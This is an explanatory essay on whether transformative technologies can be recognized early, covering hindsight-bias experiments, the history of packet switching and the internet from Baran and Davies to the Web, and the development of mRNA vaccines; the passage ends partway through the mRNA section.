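# Recognizing transformative technologies while their early forms still look unremarkable

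## What would it mean to recognize a transformative technology early?

In the late 1970s, many respected commentators called the personal computer a passing fad. Thirty years later it was nearly as common in homes as the television or the refrigerator, according to the US National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010).

Early recognition means judging a technology correctly while its success is still in doubt. Investors, research funders, regulators and military planners all want to do this, and historians argue about who managed it in the past. The internet, mRNA vaccines and deep learning (the method behind today's AI systems) each spent years in forms that most informed people passed over. Whether it is fair to call those people inattentive depends on what they could have known and exactly what they would have had to get right.

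### Terms

A *transformative technology* is one whose spread changes how a large part of the economy, science or daily life works. Because this definition is about effects, inspecting a technology is not enough to determine whether it qualifies. The definition is also imprecise, because there is no agreed measure of "a large part".

Economists have a narrower idea, the *general-purpose technology*, which Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg developed in the 1990s. The US National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists the usual conditions: wide use, room for continuing technical improvement, and the capacity to enable innovation in the industries that apply it. Steam engines, electricity, semiconductors and the internet qualify. The factory system and the discipline of chemical engineering also qualify, though neither is a device. A new kind of vaccine could transform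 medicine without qualifying, because industries such as banking and car making couldn't build on it.

The National Research Council's term, "disruptive technology", is broader than either. It covers anything that displaces an established product or creates a new market. The DVD counts because the split between tapes and discs in home viewing went from 90/10 to 10/90 in under five years. Few people would call the DVD transformative, so findings about disruptive technologies apply only partly to transformative ones.

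A *precursor* is an early working form, result or component from which a later technology developed. Strictly speaking, an observer can apply the label only afterwards, because at the time nobody knows whether an odd machine or a surprising laboratory result will lead to anything. The word therefore also has to cover promising early forms that came to nothing.

A *complement* is something else a technology needs before it is useful. One complement to the personal computer was VisiCalc, the first important spreadsheet program, which the National Research Council credits with spurring the machine's growth. The council's military example is the intercontinental missile, which combined a rocket motor, a nuclear warhead and the guidance system that made the weapon effective. An observer who understood rocket motors but not guidance would have misjudged the missile.

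The term *weak signal* comes from business strategy and means an early, ambiguous sign of a change that may or may not become important. In *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals*, Ansoff (1975) noted that most of the firms caught unprepared by the oil crisis of the 1970s already had modern forecasting and planning systems. Because these systems had not prevented the surprise, he argued that managers would have to notice and act on information while it was still incomplete.

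Researchers have never agreed on what makes a signal weak. *Unifying weak signals definitions to improve construct understanding* (van Veen and Ortt, 2021) found 68 definitions in the literature, the most popular of which appeared only five times. It proposes measuring weakness by distance from what the observer already knows and believes. Under that definition, the same news can be weak for one person and strong for another. For example, *Mental Models of the Environment Particular to Weak Signal Analysis* (van Veen, Ortt and Badke-Schaub, 2018) notes that people took the early internet for a toy, a weapon or a sales technology, among other things.

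Other researchers prefer a definition based on counts. Ebadi, Auger and Gauthier (2022), in *Detecting Emerging Technologies and their Evolution using Deep Learning*, follow earlier work in treating a weak signal as a term that is still rare in the scientific literature but whose use is growing fast. These definitions can pick out different signals. A rare, fast-growing term may already be familiar to the few specialists who use it, while a chief executive may still be unaware of a trend that is widely covered in the journals.

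Noticing a signal is also only the first step. According to van Veen and Ortt, a person has to perceive a signal, interpret it and then act on it, and can drop it at any of these points. Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, saw the iPhone in 2007 but judged it too expensive and inconvenient to be a serious competitor. Van Veen and Ortt say he didn't know about the subscription model, the complement that would get the phone into wide use.

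### Where a technology looks unremarkable

The National Research Council divides the life of a disruptive technology into six stages:

1. Someone conceives of it in theory.
2. A laboratory builds a prototype that proves the concept.
3. Its developers look for money to develop it further. The council remarks that this is "the phase where many waver".
4. It reaches niche markets, early adopters or some limited application.
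5. The mass market accepts it.
6. Something else replaces it, or its market vanishes.

Recognizing a transformative technology early means recognizing it while it is still a prototype or a niche product. Before the prototype there is only an idea, and ideas are easy to come up with. After mass adoption anyone can see what has happened. In between, the technology works, but it usually performs worse or costs more than the established alternative, or serves people whom nobody regards as important customers. The personal computer was at the niche stage when Commodore, Tandy and Apple were selling the first popular models. Its move to the mass market depended on three things that were barely visible in the machine itself: software such as VisiCalc, IBM's decision to let other firms build compatible parts, and Taiwanese manufacturers who brought the price down.

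Technologies develop less neatly than the scheme suggests. The council itself calls the usual S-shaped curve of performance over time an oversimplification, since most technologies go through several. A technology can also be in niche use for one purpose while researchers are still building prototypes for another. The larger problem, and I think the one most likely to mislead a reader, is that the council describes the path of technologies that succeeded.

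The scheme doesn't include how many prototypes never got funding or how many niche products never reached a wider market. Someone looking at a working prototype can therefore use it to identify what would have to happen next, but not to estimate how likely that is.

### Four things to get right

"Seeing it coming" bundles together at least four separate judgements:

- that the technology will work
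- how large its effect will be
- what people will use it for
- when all this will happen

A person can be right about one of these and wrong about the rest. The promoters of the Segway, a self-balancing electric scooter that went on sale in the early 2000s, were right that it would work. They also said it would change how people get around, but they were wrong about both the size of its effect and how it would be used. Police forces and security firms found it handy, while ordinary consumers did not take it up for everyday travel. We can't judge the promoters' timing, because the change they predicted never came.

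A prediction can also be right about the size of a change but mostly wrong about the reason for it. An enthusiast in 1977, for example, might have predicted that every home would have a computer because families would want to do complicated calculations.

These judgements require different knowledge. Whether a technology will work is mainly a question for scientists and engineers. How big it becomes and what it is used for depend on complements and on what people turn out to want, and the inventor may know no more about these than anyone else. Timing is probably the hardest to judge, because it depends on when the last missing complement arrives. It is also the easiest to leave out, but nobody can ever disprove a forecast that a technology will matter "eventually".

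How much of this an early observer needs to know depends on the decision. An investor who is right about everything except the date can still go bankrupt, but a government deciding whether to continue a small research programme can decide well knowing only that the technology might work and would have a large effect if it did.

### Misses and false alarms

If the judgement is reduced to a yes or a no, there are two ways to be wrong.

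| | It becomes transformative | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Observer judged it likely to** | Early recognition | False alarm |
| **Observer judged it unlikely to** | Miss | Correct dismissal |

The commentators who called the personal computer a fad missed a transformative technology. The Segway and cold fusion were false alarms, for different reasons. Too few people bought the Segway. The media widely publicized cold fusion, the supposed production of nuclear energy at room temperature, before other scientists found that it didn't work.

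An observer can easily avoid missing a transformative technology by praising every new device, or avoid false alarms by dismissing them all. If transformative technologies are rare, someone who dismisses everything will even be right most of the time. So we can learn little about an observer's skill from a famous success until we know what else that observer praised. Those records are hard to find because people rarely write histories of correct dismissals.

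Advice that reduces one error can easily increase the other. The National Research Council suggests that forecasters listen to a broad range of opinion, including sceptics, to weed out technologies that will disappoint. That seems sensible for cold fusion, but the personal computer had sceptics too, and a forecaster who deferred to them would have missed it.

A careful observer would also give a probability rather than a yes or no. Someone who gave a technology a 20% chance of becoming transformative when colleagues gave it 1% had seen something real, even though both would have answered "probably not."

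### Hindsight bias

People looking back at a success tend to think it was more predictable than it was. Psychologists call this *hindsight bias*. The classic demonstration is Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003).

Fischhoff gave students passages of about 150 words on events they were unlikely to know. One described the British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and offered four possible endings. One group read only the passage. Four other groups read the same passage with an extra sentence that presented one of the endings as what had actually happened, so three of these four groups received a false ending. Everyone then estimated how probable each ending had been, in the light of the passage. With about 20 students in each group, the average estimates for the Gurkha campaign were:

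| Ending | Estimate by students given no ending | Estimate by students given this ending as true |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Whichever ending the students received, they found it more probable than the students who had received none. Across four events and several groups of students, Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons and the estimate rose in all of them, by 10.8 percentage points on average. (The British victory, the example that people usually quote, showed the largest rise of the 24.)

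The students' sense of which facts mattered changed as well. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of this detail at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won. Similarly, an early laboratory result can look like the decisive clue once the technology has succeeded and like a curiosity if it hasn't.

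Learning how something turned out is evidence, so perhaps people should raise their estimates of how likely it was. Fischhoff accepted that this could partly explain his results, since nobody can say what the true probability of a one-off war was. Two further experiments avoided the problem by asking questions with checkable answers. In one, students who knew an ending had to respond as they would have without knowing it. In the other, they had to guess the answers of students who didn't know it. Their estimates for the ending they had read were still too high, by 9.2 points in the first experiment and 8.7 in the second, and neither figure was significantly lower than the original 10.8.

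Hindsight also distorts people's memories of their own predictions. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various outcomes. Weeks or months later, the same people remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to outcomes they believed had happened. This is a good reason to be wary of anyone who says, decades later, that they always knew a technology would succeed.

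Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, with 890 participants, found a fairly large effect of 0.60 standard deviations. In one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) tested 431 people in Brazil. They found no significant difference in their main analysis and an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled all the comparisons. The other failure has a very similar design and an almost identically worded result, so the two may not be independent. The size of the effect in short written passages is therefore uncertain. However, the evidence for the bias in general extends well beyond these passages, as researchers have also found it in medical diagnosis, patent disputes and court judgements.

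Knowing about hindsight bias doesn't seem to protect anyone from it. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concludes that warnings have no discernible effect, but that helping people reconstruct how things looked at the time might help. For historians of technology, that means working only from what was available at the time. A historian following this rule would date every piece of evidence, prefer a grant review or memo from the period to a later memoir, record the doubters' reasons in their strongest form, and look at rival projects that seemed just as promising in the same year.

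But the rule only governs how historians read the evidence about a technology, not how they choose which technology to study. Historians who look for early signs of the internet already know that it succeeded.

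## What could be seen of the internet before the 1990s, and who saw it?

The internet depends on *packet switching*, a way for many computers to share the same communication lines. Engineers in the United States and Britain developed it in the 1960s, about thirty years before most people heard of the internet. The people who knew the most about communication lines worked for telephone companies, and most of them thought packet switching was a bad idea.

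### Circuits and packets

Telephone networks at the time used *circuit switching*. When someone dialled a number, the exchanges connected a chain of lines between the two phones and reserved it until somebody hung up. This works well for conversation but is wasteful for computers, because a person at a terminal types a short command, waits and then reads the reply, leaving the line idle for most of the call.

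Packet switching doesn't reserve a line at all. Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND, a research institute that the US Air Force had set up, designed one of the first systems. As Baran (2002) explains in *The Beginnings of Packet Switching*, it would have worked roughly like this:

1. The sender's equipment cuts a message into short blocks, now called packets. Baran's were 1,024 bits long.
2. It gives each packet a header containing the addresses of the sender and receiver, a serial number and a value for detecting errors.
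3. The packet goes to the nearest node, a small computer that stores it for a moment, checks it and picks the outgoing line that currently looks fastest.
4. The node keeps a copy until the next node confirms that the packet arrived intact. If no confirmation comes, it sends the packet again.
5. Every later node does the same, so packets from one message can take different routes.
6. The receiver's equipment uses the serial numbers to put the packets back in order.

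Many users can share a line this way, each using capacity only when they have something to send. The network can also route around damage. When RAND simulated the sudden destruction of half the nodes, the rest were routing traffic effectively again within a second.

Telephone engineers had some good reasons to doubt Baran's design. In AT&T's analogue network, a call could pass through at most five switches in a row before the sound became unacceptable, and Baran wanted messages to pass through many more. He planned to send everything in digital form so that each node could restore the signal exactly. But every node would also need its own computer, and every packet would have to carry addresses, whereas a telephone caller gives a number only once per call. Baran recalls that many of the people who looked after telephone lines took him for "a complete fraud who didn't understand how a telephone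 worked".

The objection about cost was reasonable in 1960 but soon became outdated. *Computer Networks The ALOHA System*, an early paper on a network in Hawaii, explains that packet switching had become feasible only in the previous few years, as computers got faster and cheaper. Even some computer companies missed this. Larry Roberts, the engineer in charge when the US government asked for bids to build a packet network in 1968, said in an interview that IBM and Control Data declined because they didn't believe a small enough computer was possible (Caribiner Group, *Larry Roberts*, 1994). Other bidders proposed using a minicomputer that was already on sale.

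### Baran, Davies and the ARPANET

Baran wanted a military command network that could survive a nuclear attack. He began work in 1960 and published the full design in a series of reports, *On Distributed Communications* (Baran, 1964). He also saw civilian uses, and in 1962 he was already asking whether it was time to plan a "new and possibly non-existent public utility" for digital data (Hauben, *The Birth and Development of the ARPANET*). The Air Force liked the design, but a defence agency with little understanding of digital communication would have built it. Baran persuaded RAND to withdraw the proposal because he thought a botched network would discredit the idea.

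Donald Davies, at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, reached nearly the same design in 1965 without knowing of Baran's work, and even chose the same packet length. He wanted people to be able to use distant computers interactively, not to build a network that could survive a war. History of Computer Communications' *Donald Davies* traces the idea to meetings that year about sharing a computer among many users. That two people with such different aims reached nearly the same design suggests that anyone who knew both computers and communications could have come up with it.

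Davies proposed that the British Post Office, which ran the country's telephones, build a prototype. Its staff attended his lecture in 1966 and responded with "polite interest, but no serious consideration", according to *Packet Switching*, a history of the British work. His laboratory could afford a network with only one switching node.

The third group was at the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which had money to fund computing research for the US Defense Department. History of Computer Communications' *Planning the ARPANET* describes how Robert Taylor, who took over ARPA's computing office in 1966, needed a separate terminal in his office for each of three computers. Connecting the computers seemed to him the obvious next step. He recruited Roberts to do it, and Roberts learned about Davies's and Baran's work at a conference in October 1967.

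He could have heard of Baran earlier from J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist who had run the same ARPA office from 1962 to 1964 and already knew Baran's work. In Pelkey's *Interview of Joseph Carl Robnett (J.C.R.) Licklider* (2016), recorded in 1988, Licklider says he didn't realize until very late that others in ARPA's network group had never heard of it. Baran's reports had been available for three years by then, but they dealt with surviving a missile attack, and the people who most needed them were thinking about sharing computers.

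ARPA's network, the ARPANET, linked its first four sites by the end of 1969. History of Computer Communications' *Commercializing Arpanet 1972* estimates that it cost about $10 million over four years, a small share of the $833 million ARPA was spending in total. Its intended users had not asked for it. Roberts recalls in the 1994 interview that Marvin Minsky at MIT and John McCarthy at Stanford, two founders of AI research, did not want strangers using their machines. ARPA was paying for those machines, so Roberts could tell the universities that they would get no new computers until they had used up what the network offered. Within a couple of years, the universities were enthusiastic.

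### What Licklider and Taylor expected

The most impressive early forecast was in *The Computer as a Communication Device* (Licklider and Taylor, 1968), which predicted that people would soon "communicate more effectively through a machine than face to face". It was published a year before the first ARPANET node was switched on.

Licklider and Taylor had some evidence. About a thousand people were already using a handful of large shared computers at places such as MIT and Berkeley, and had begun to work together through them. The two men had also just attended a project meeting at which everyone followed the speaker's outline and files on shared screens and could point to items with a mouse. They thought the group got a week's work done in two days. They admitted that some of their colleagues were confident "to the point of religious zeal".

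They also estimated that an hour online would cost a user about $16 at 1968 prices, including $5 for a share of a processor and $3 for the line. The costs of processing and storage had been halving at least every two years for two decades, and three more halvings would cut the $5 to less than 65 cents by 1974. The cost of the line was falling much more slowly, so they expected it to become the largest item, and they called this the strongest damper on their hopes. Part of the problem was that telephone companies would not rent out a line for less than a minute at a time, when a computer user might need it for a fraction of a second.

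"The Computer as a Communication Device" (1968) correctly predicted that computer networks would work and have large effects. It described a "network of networks" and online communities based on shared interests instead of location, and it asked whether being online would be a privilege or a right. Its predictions about how people would use these networks were less accurate. It said "You will not send a letter or a telegram", because people would link their files together instead, and it expected business trips to become rare. It also described a program that would know its owner's friends and priorities and deal with minor matters on the owner's behalf, which didn't exist in any convincing form for another half century.

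The weakest part of their forecast was the timing. They thought working systems might reach critical size in as little as six years if everyone joined in, but six years later the ARPANET had 46 nodes.

### AT&T turns it down

ARPA was a research agency and had no authority to run a communications service, so by 1971 Roberts was looking for someone to take over the ARPANET. AT&T, which had a near-monopoly on American long-distance lines, was the obvious candidate. Witnesses disagree about what Roberts offered AT&T.

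Roberts gave his earliest account of AT&T's refusal in a 1978 journal article. A Usenet post, *What if?* (eagle!wdr, 1981), quotes it and sarcastically proposes a moment of silence for AT&T's foresight. Roberts wrote that ARPA had asked whether AT&T was interested in "taking over part of the ARPANET" and offering a public service, and that AT&T declined. In a later interview that appears in Vice's *AT&T Could Have Bought the Internet in 1971*, he says he made "an official offer to them to buy the network", and that ARPA would basically have given it away.

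Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's protocols, writes that as far as he knows nobody asked AT&T to take over the network. The company was only "invited to participate in it and declined", he says in Cerf (2019), *New journal article on IMPs, modems and gateways*, a message to a mailing list for internet historians. He was answering Alex McKenzie, an engineer who had worked on the ARPANET from the start. McKenzie had quoted another interview in which Roberts said that AT&T's Washington office was excited and that Bell Labs, the company's research arm, set up a huge committee, but that AT&T never replied. Roberts said he found out indirectly that Bell Labs had judged the network incompatible with its plans.

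Roberts is the better witness on whether anyone approached AT&T, since he would have done it himself and he described it in print within about seven years. Cerf was a graduate student in 1971 and might not have known. But the story rests almost entirely on Roberts, and his versions differ on whether he offered part of the network or all of it, and on whether AT&T ever answered. The safest conclusion is that he proposed some kind of transfer and AT&T didn't want it.

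AT&T's reasons for rejecting packet switching are easier to establish. Leonard Kleinrock, whose group at UCLA tested the early network, describes them in *History of Tier 1 Networks* (Kleinrock, 2026). At first the company said that packet switching wouldn't work, and that it wanted nothing to do with it even if it did. Kleinrock thought this foolish at the time, but now thinks it made short-term sense, because a national service would have needed about a billion dollars of investment and there was no significant demand for data communication.

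The relative sizes of the two networks support him. In 1970 the American telephone network served 100 million telephones and was worth about $50 billion, according to figures Abramson quotes in *Packet switching with satellites*. In April 1971 the ARPANET connected 23 computers. Someone at AT&T would have needed a strong belief about the future to pay much attention to it.

Roberts also approached Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), the contractor that had built the ARPANET, but even BBN hesitated, because it saw itself as a supplier to the government and did not want to run a network. It created a subsidiary called Telenet in December 1971, but felt pressure to act only when three of its employees left to start a rival service. BBN then hired Roberts to run Telenet. When a telephone company bought Telenet in 1979, BBN received $13.9 million for its $5.3 million investment, a decent return but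 much less than one might expect from recognizing the internet in 1972.

AT&T eventually changed its mind about data and launched a service called Net 1000 in 1983. The service bundled in storage and computing that large companies didn't need, and by Kleinrock's account AT&T closed it at a loss of around $1 billion. The company had recognized the demand but still had to work out what customers would want.

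### Growth and an unplanned use

*The ARPANET & Computer Networks* (Roberts, 1995) lists a service for messages between people among the five reasons for a network in Roberts's 1967 plan. But the 1967 paper added that this was "not an important motivation for a network of scientific computers". The network's main purpose was to let researchers use distant programs and machines.

By the autumn of 1973 almost everyone who had worked on the ARPANET was using email. Licklider and a colleague, quoted by Hauben, liked that people could write tersely and make typing mistakes without causing offence, even to a senior person they hardly knew. They also liked that, unlike a telephone call, a message left a record and didn't require both people to be free at the same time. In its 1978 completion report, BBN called email the "largest single surprise" of the programme and predicted that it would sweep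 the country. Insiders had therefore recognized this unplanned use well over a decade before the public took it up.

Anyone who asked could also have learned how fast the network was growing. Hauben gives the early figures below, and Mark Lottor of SRI International, a research institute in California, published the later ones in 1992.

| Date | Connected computers |
|---|---|
| December 1969 | 4 |
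| April 1971 | 23 |
| September 1973 | 45 |
| 1977 | 111 |
| August 1981 | 213 |
| August 1983 | 562 |
| October 1985 | 1,961 |
| December 1987 | 28,174 |
| July 1989 | 130,000 |
| January 1992 | 727,000 |

Hauben puts the 1983 figure at 4,000, which is hard to reconcile with Lottor's count for that year or for 1985. The sudden jumps are less reliable than the overall trend because the early rows cover the ARPANET, the later ones cover the wider internet, and Lottor's counting method changed during the 1980s.

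The early figures in this table did not make the outcome obvious, because the growth rate was far from constant. Between 1973 and 1981 the number of computers doubled about every three and a half years. Someone who extended that trend from 1981 would have predicted about 1,000 computers for the summer of 1989, but the true number was 130 times larger. Traffic grew faster at first, from 1 million packets a day in 1972 to 2.9 million in September 1973. Even so, a careful observer in 1981 could reasonably have seen a useful research network growing at a moderate pace.

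In 1974 Cerf and Robert Kahn published the design that became TCP/IP, a set of rules that lets separate networks exchange packets. The ARPANET switched to it on 1 January 1983, and from then on a university could join by connecting its whole local network. In 1986 the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of basic research, started NSFNET, a national network for universities that also used TCP/IP. The foundation barred most commercial traffic from NSFNET, so private companies built their own networks. It gradually relaxed this restriction and shut down the NSFNET backbone in April 1995, leaving the traffic to commercial operators.

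### The second round of misjudgements

By the late 1980s few engineers doubted that computers would communicate over packet networks. They disagreed about which protocols those networks would use, and many well-informed people expected TCP/IP to lose.

TCP/IP's main rival was Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a set of standards that governments, telephone companies and computer manufacturers were developing through the International Organization for Standardization. OSI had the formal backing that TCP/IP lacked. In 1988 the US government, which had paid for TCP/IP's development, announced that federal agencies would have to buy OSI products from 1990. But TCP/IP was already running on thousands of machines and was free to use, while OSI's committees were still working through a long list of standards. The government dropped the requirement in 1995.

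European telephone administrations had taken packet switching more seriously than AT&T had. The British Post Office approved an experimental public service in 1973 and opened it formally in 1977. But John Day, another network engineer in the exchange with Kleinrock, recalls that Europe's telephone monopolies obstructed an early research network there so much that it barely got started. He thinks the United States was lucky that AT&T didn't become interested sooner.

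The World Wide Web had a cool reception. Tim Berners-Lee, a programmer at the CERN physics laboratory near Geneva, proposed it in March 1989 as a way to keep track of the laboratory's documents. His manager wrote "Vague but exciting" on the cover. When Berners-Lee submitted a paper to the main conference on hypertext (text with links) in 1991, the organizers rejected it and allowed him only a demonstration. The Web was crude by the standards of that field, since its links ran in one direction and broke whenever someone moved a page. But one-way links also let anyone link to a page without asking its owner. Matthew Gray, a student at MIT, counted 130 websites in June 1993 and 23,500 two years later.

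The companies trying to bring ordinary households online mostly invested in closed services. Subscribers to CompuServe, Prodigy and America Online saw what the company had chosen to offer. That choice of business was defensible, since these firms had millions of paying customers by 1995, while the internet had no billing system, no editors and nobody in charge.

The best-known dismissal of the internet came from Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who had been online for two decades and had become famous for tracking a computer intruder across the network. In a February 1995 article for *Newsweek*, he wrote that "No online database will replace your daily newspaper" and mocked the idea that people would buy books over the internet. When he had searched for the date of the Battle of Trafalgar, he had found hundreds of files and no easy way to tell which were useful. He also pointed out that there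 was no trustworthy way to send money online.

Stoll's complaints were mostly accurate, but he treated the internet's lack of complementary tools, such as good search engines and secure payments, as permanent. Many people had a strong incentive to build those tools, and Amazon began selling books online that July. Others with deep technical knowledge also had doubts. Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of the Ethernet local network, forecast in late 1995 that the internet would collapse the following year.

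Bill Gates recognized the internet's importance late, but in time for Microsoft to respond. In a memo to the company's executives on 26 May 1995, he called the internet "the most important single development to come along since the IBM PC" and said he had raised his estimate of its importance in several stages. He was worried partly because he had found almost no files in Microsoft's formats in ten hours of browsing. By then the internet already connected several million computers, and Netscape dominated the browser market. Still, Microsoft reacted quickly for a large company. It released its own browser in August, although that month it also launched a closed online service of the kind the Web was about to make obsolete.

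### What was foreseeable

An informed observer in the mid-1970s could have predicted with some confidence that computers would share cheap packet networks. Roberts had compared the falling cost of computing with the cost of lines, and in the 1994 interview he says packet switching was already four or five times cheaper than circuit switching in 1969. He was an interested party speaking 25 years later, but there was published evidence at the time. *ARPANET Management Study* (Baran, Caulkins and colleagues, 1974) reported to ARPA that the network worked "at marginal costs lower than any present alternative". It also anticipated civilian demand and recommended that all packet networks be able to connect to one another. The study was on public sale. Its authors, who included Baran and Cerf, were hardly neutral, but a sceptic could have checked the claim by looking at a working network.

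Hardly anyone foresaw what the public would do with the internet. Licklider and Taylor came closest, but they were thinking mainly of professionals working together. Roberts said in 1994 that the network had developed much as he first imagined, though far more slowly. By then he had seen the Web, so he may have remembered his early ideas as clearer than they were.

Predicting which network would win was even harder. As late as August 1994, Roberts was putting his hopes in ATM, a technology that telephone companies favoured, and said it was "now going to take over all of communications technology". ATM sent data in small packets of fixed size along paths set up in advance. Telephone companies did use it widely for a while, but voice, video and nearly everything else ended up travelling over the internet's own protocols, which had grown out of the network Roberts built.

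## Why did mRNA vaccines look like a poor bet until 2020?

Sceptics of mRNA vaccines had no published human trials against infectious diseases to examine until 2017, whereas sceptics of packet switching could already visit a working network in 1974. No regulator approved an mRNA vaccine until December 2020, thirty years after the first successful experiment in mice.

### How the vaccines work

A cell's genes stay in its nucleus. To make a protein, the cell copies the relevant gene into messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries the instructions out to the machinery that builds proteins. Most older vaccines contain a weakened or killed virus, or a piece of one. An mRNA vaccine contains only the instructions for a piece, and the recipient's cells do the manufacturing. Chaudhary, Weissman and Whitehead (2021), in *mRNA vaccines for infectious diseases*, describe the process roughly as follows:

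1. Scientists read the virus's genome and choose a protein for the immune system to learn to recognize. For COVID-19 this was the spike protein on the virus's surface.
2. They put the gene for it into a loop of DNA, and an enzyme copies the gene into mRNA. This step needs no living cells.
3. They mix the mRNA with fatty molecules, which close around it to form tiny particles.
4. After the injection, the recipient's cells absorb the particles and make the protein for a short time.
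5. The immune system reacts to the protein and remembers it.

Most of this stays the same from one disease to the next, so a manufacturer can quickly switch to making a vaccine for a new virus. A five-litre tank can produce almost a million doses in one reaction.

These advantages were clear early on, but mRNA faced three obstacles. It breaks down easily, and enzymes that destroy it are everywhere. The immune system treats foreign RNA as a sign of infection and attacks it. And mRNA's large size and electric charge keep it from passing through a cell's outer membrane without help.

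### Removing the obstacles

In 1988 Robert Malone, a graduate student at the Salk Institute, got mRNA into cells in a dish by mixing it with droplets of fat. He wrote in his notes that it might be possible to treat RNA as a drug. Two years later Jon Wolff, Malone and others injected bare mRNA into the muscles of mice, and the muscles made the protein it encoded. A French group soon used mRNA to provoke an immune response to a flu protein, also in mice.

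Researchers gradually made mRNA less fragile by protecting the two ends of the molecule and packaging it in fat, which kept away the enzymes that break it down.

The immune reaction was harder to understand. Katalin Karikó, a biochemist at the University of Pennsylvania, wanted to use mRNA to give patients proteins they lacked. In 1997 she met Drew Weissman, an immunologist who wanted to make an HIV vaccine. They put mRNA for an HIV protein into dendritic cells, which detect invaders and alert the rest of the immune system. The cells made the protein but also became inflamed. At first the inflammation looked like an advantage because activated dendritic cells are better at stimulating other immune cells, according to the Nobel Prize's *Discoveries concerning nucleoside base modifications* (2023).

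In *Suppression of RNA Recognition by Toll-like Receptors*, Karikó, Buckstein and colleagues (2005) investigated why some RNA provokes an immune reaction. They gave human dendritic cells RNA from various natural sources and measured how much of an inflammatory signalling protein the cells released. RNA from bacteria provoked a strong reaction, while most RNA from mammals provoked a weak one. Mammalian RNA has many more small chemical changes to its building blocks, so the team suspected that these changes suppressed the reaction.

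To test this, they made RNA in the laboratory and replaced one or two of its four building blocks with modified versions. They tried five modifications on cells engineered to carry particular RNA sensors. All five stopped two of the sensors from responding, and two also stopped a third. In dendritic cells taken directly from blood, only changes to the building block uridine worked. One of these changes replaced uridine with pseudouridine, a natural variant. In laboratory-grown dendritic cells, three to six modified blocks in a strand of 1,571 noticeably weakened the reaction, and 14 to 29 halved it.

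The paper's abstract presents this as a discovery about how the immune system recognizes bacteria and dying tissue, and doesn't mention vaccines. In 2008, the group reported that mRNA with pseudouridine also produced more protein, the result that would matter most to a drug company. Stuart's *In Gratitude for mRNA Vaccines* puts the increase at up to 1,000-fold.

Getting mRNA into cells safely was the problem that took longest to solve. Positively charged fats cling to negatively charged RNA, and from the late 1980s researchers used them to carry mRNA into cells in a dish, but these fats had toxic effects in animals. Pieter Cullis's laboratory at the University of British Columbia developed *ionizable* lipids, fats whose charge depends on the acidity of their surroundings. They are positive in the acid used during manufacture, so they enclose the RNA. They are neutral in the bloodstream and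 do much less harm there. When a cell takes the particle into an acidic compartment, the lipids become positive again, which helps the RNA escape into the rest of the cell.

Companies developed these *lipid nanoparticles* largely to carry a different type of RNA, short strands that switch genes off. The first such drug, Onpattro, won US approval in 2018. According to Stuart, the clinical evidence that nanoparticles could deliver an mRNA vaccine came in 2017, from tests of vaccines against two strains of bird flu.

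A rabies vaccine from the German company CureVac shows how much delivery mattered. It was the first mRNA vaccine against an infectious disease tested in humans, according to Casadevall (2021), in *The mRNA vaccine revolution is the dividend from decades of basic science*. The original version, which had no lipid nanoparticles, produced useful levels of antibodies when given with a needle-free injector, but almost none with an ordinary needle. When CureVac put rabies mRNA into lipid nanoparticles, one or two micrograms per dose were enough, compared with at least 80 in the first version.

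### How people received the 2005 result

Karikó had struggled to interest anyone in mRNA long before 2005. Rockefeller University's *Katalin Karikó* describes a series of unsuccessful grant applications and a demotion at Penn in 1995.

The 2005 paper changed little at first. Leading journals rejected it as an "incremental improvement" before *Immunity* published it, according to *Could we have had mRNA vaccines earlier?*, a history from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. The National Institutes of Health and other funders turned down proposals for the work. IFP counts two invitations to speak about the paper in the next several years, while Rockefeller University says there were none.

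Some colleagues at Penn were impressed. Harvey Friedman, who ran its infectious diseases division, told Times Higher Education that he had asked Weissman why the work wasn't appearing in the most prestigious journals, and that Weissman had replied that "no one believed the data" (*How academia shunned the science behind the Covid vaccine*, 2021). Friedman was speaking after the vaccines had succeeded, so hindsight may have shaped his memory.

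Karikó and Weissman founded RNARx but couldn't agree with Penn on a licence for their own patents, and the company closed in 2009. Penn then licensed the patents to Cellscript, a small laboratory supplier, for $300,000. Karikó later told PharmaVoice that if RNARx had got the patent, "probably there would be no Moderna".

The $300,000 price suggests that Penn saw little value in the patents, but the university also kept a share of any success, which is a sensible way to sell something whose value nobody can judge. Penn's licence income reached about $1 billion a year in 2022 and 2023, according to WHYY's *Penn expecting $467M windfall from COVID-19 vaccine royalty dispute*, mostly because of COVID-19 vaccines.

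### Who noticed, and how

Luigi Warren and Derrick Rossi at Harvard learned of Karikó and Weissman's work almost by accident. In 2007 and 2008 Warren was trying to use mRNA to turn skin cells into something like embryonic stem cells, but the cells kept reacting against it. He was close to giving up when a researcher from a nearby laboratory mentioned the pair's solution, which had been in print for at least two years. Baran's reports on packet switching had similarly been available to an ARPA team that didn't know about them. Warren and Rossi published their success in 2010, and it led to the founding of Moderna that year.

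Uğur Sahin and Özlem Türeci, the physicians who founded BioNTech in Germany in 2008, took up mRNA in the hope of making cancer vaccines. Eli Gilboa of Duke University had shown in 1996 that mRNA could be used to treat tumours in mice, but his dean refused further funding in 2005. Two established drug companies, Novartis and Shire, also set up mRNA groups in 2008. Novartis worked on vaccines and Shire on treatments that replace missing proteins. Neither stayed in the field long enough to produce a COVID-19 vaccine.

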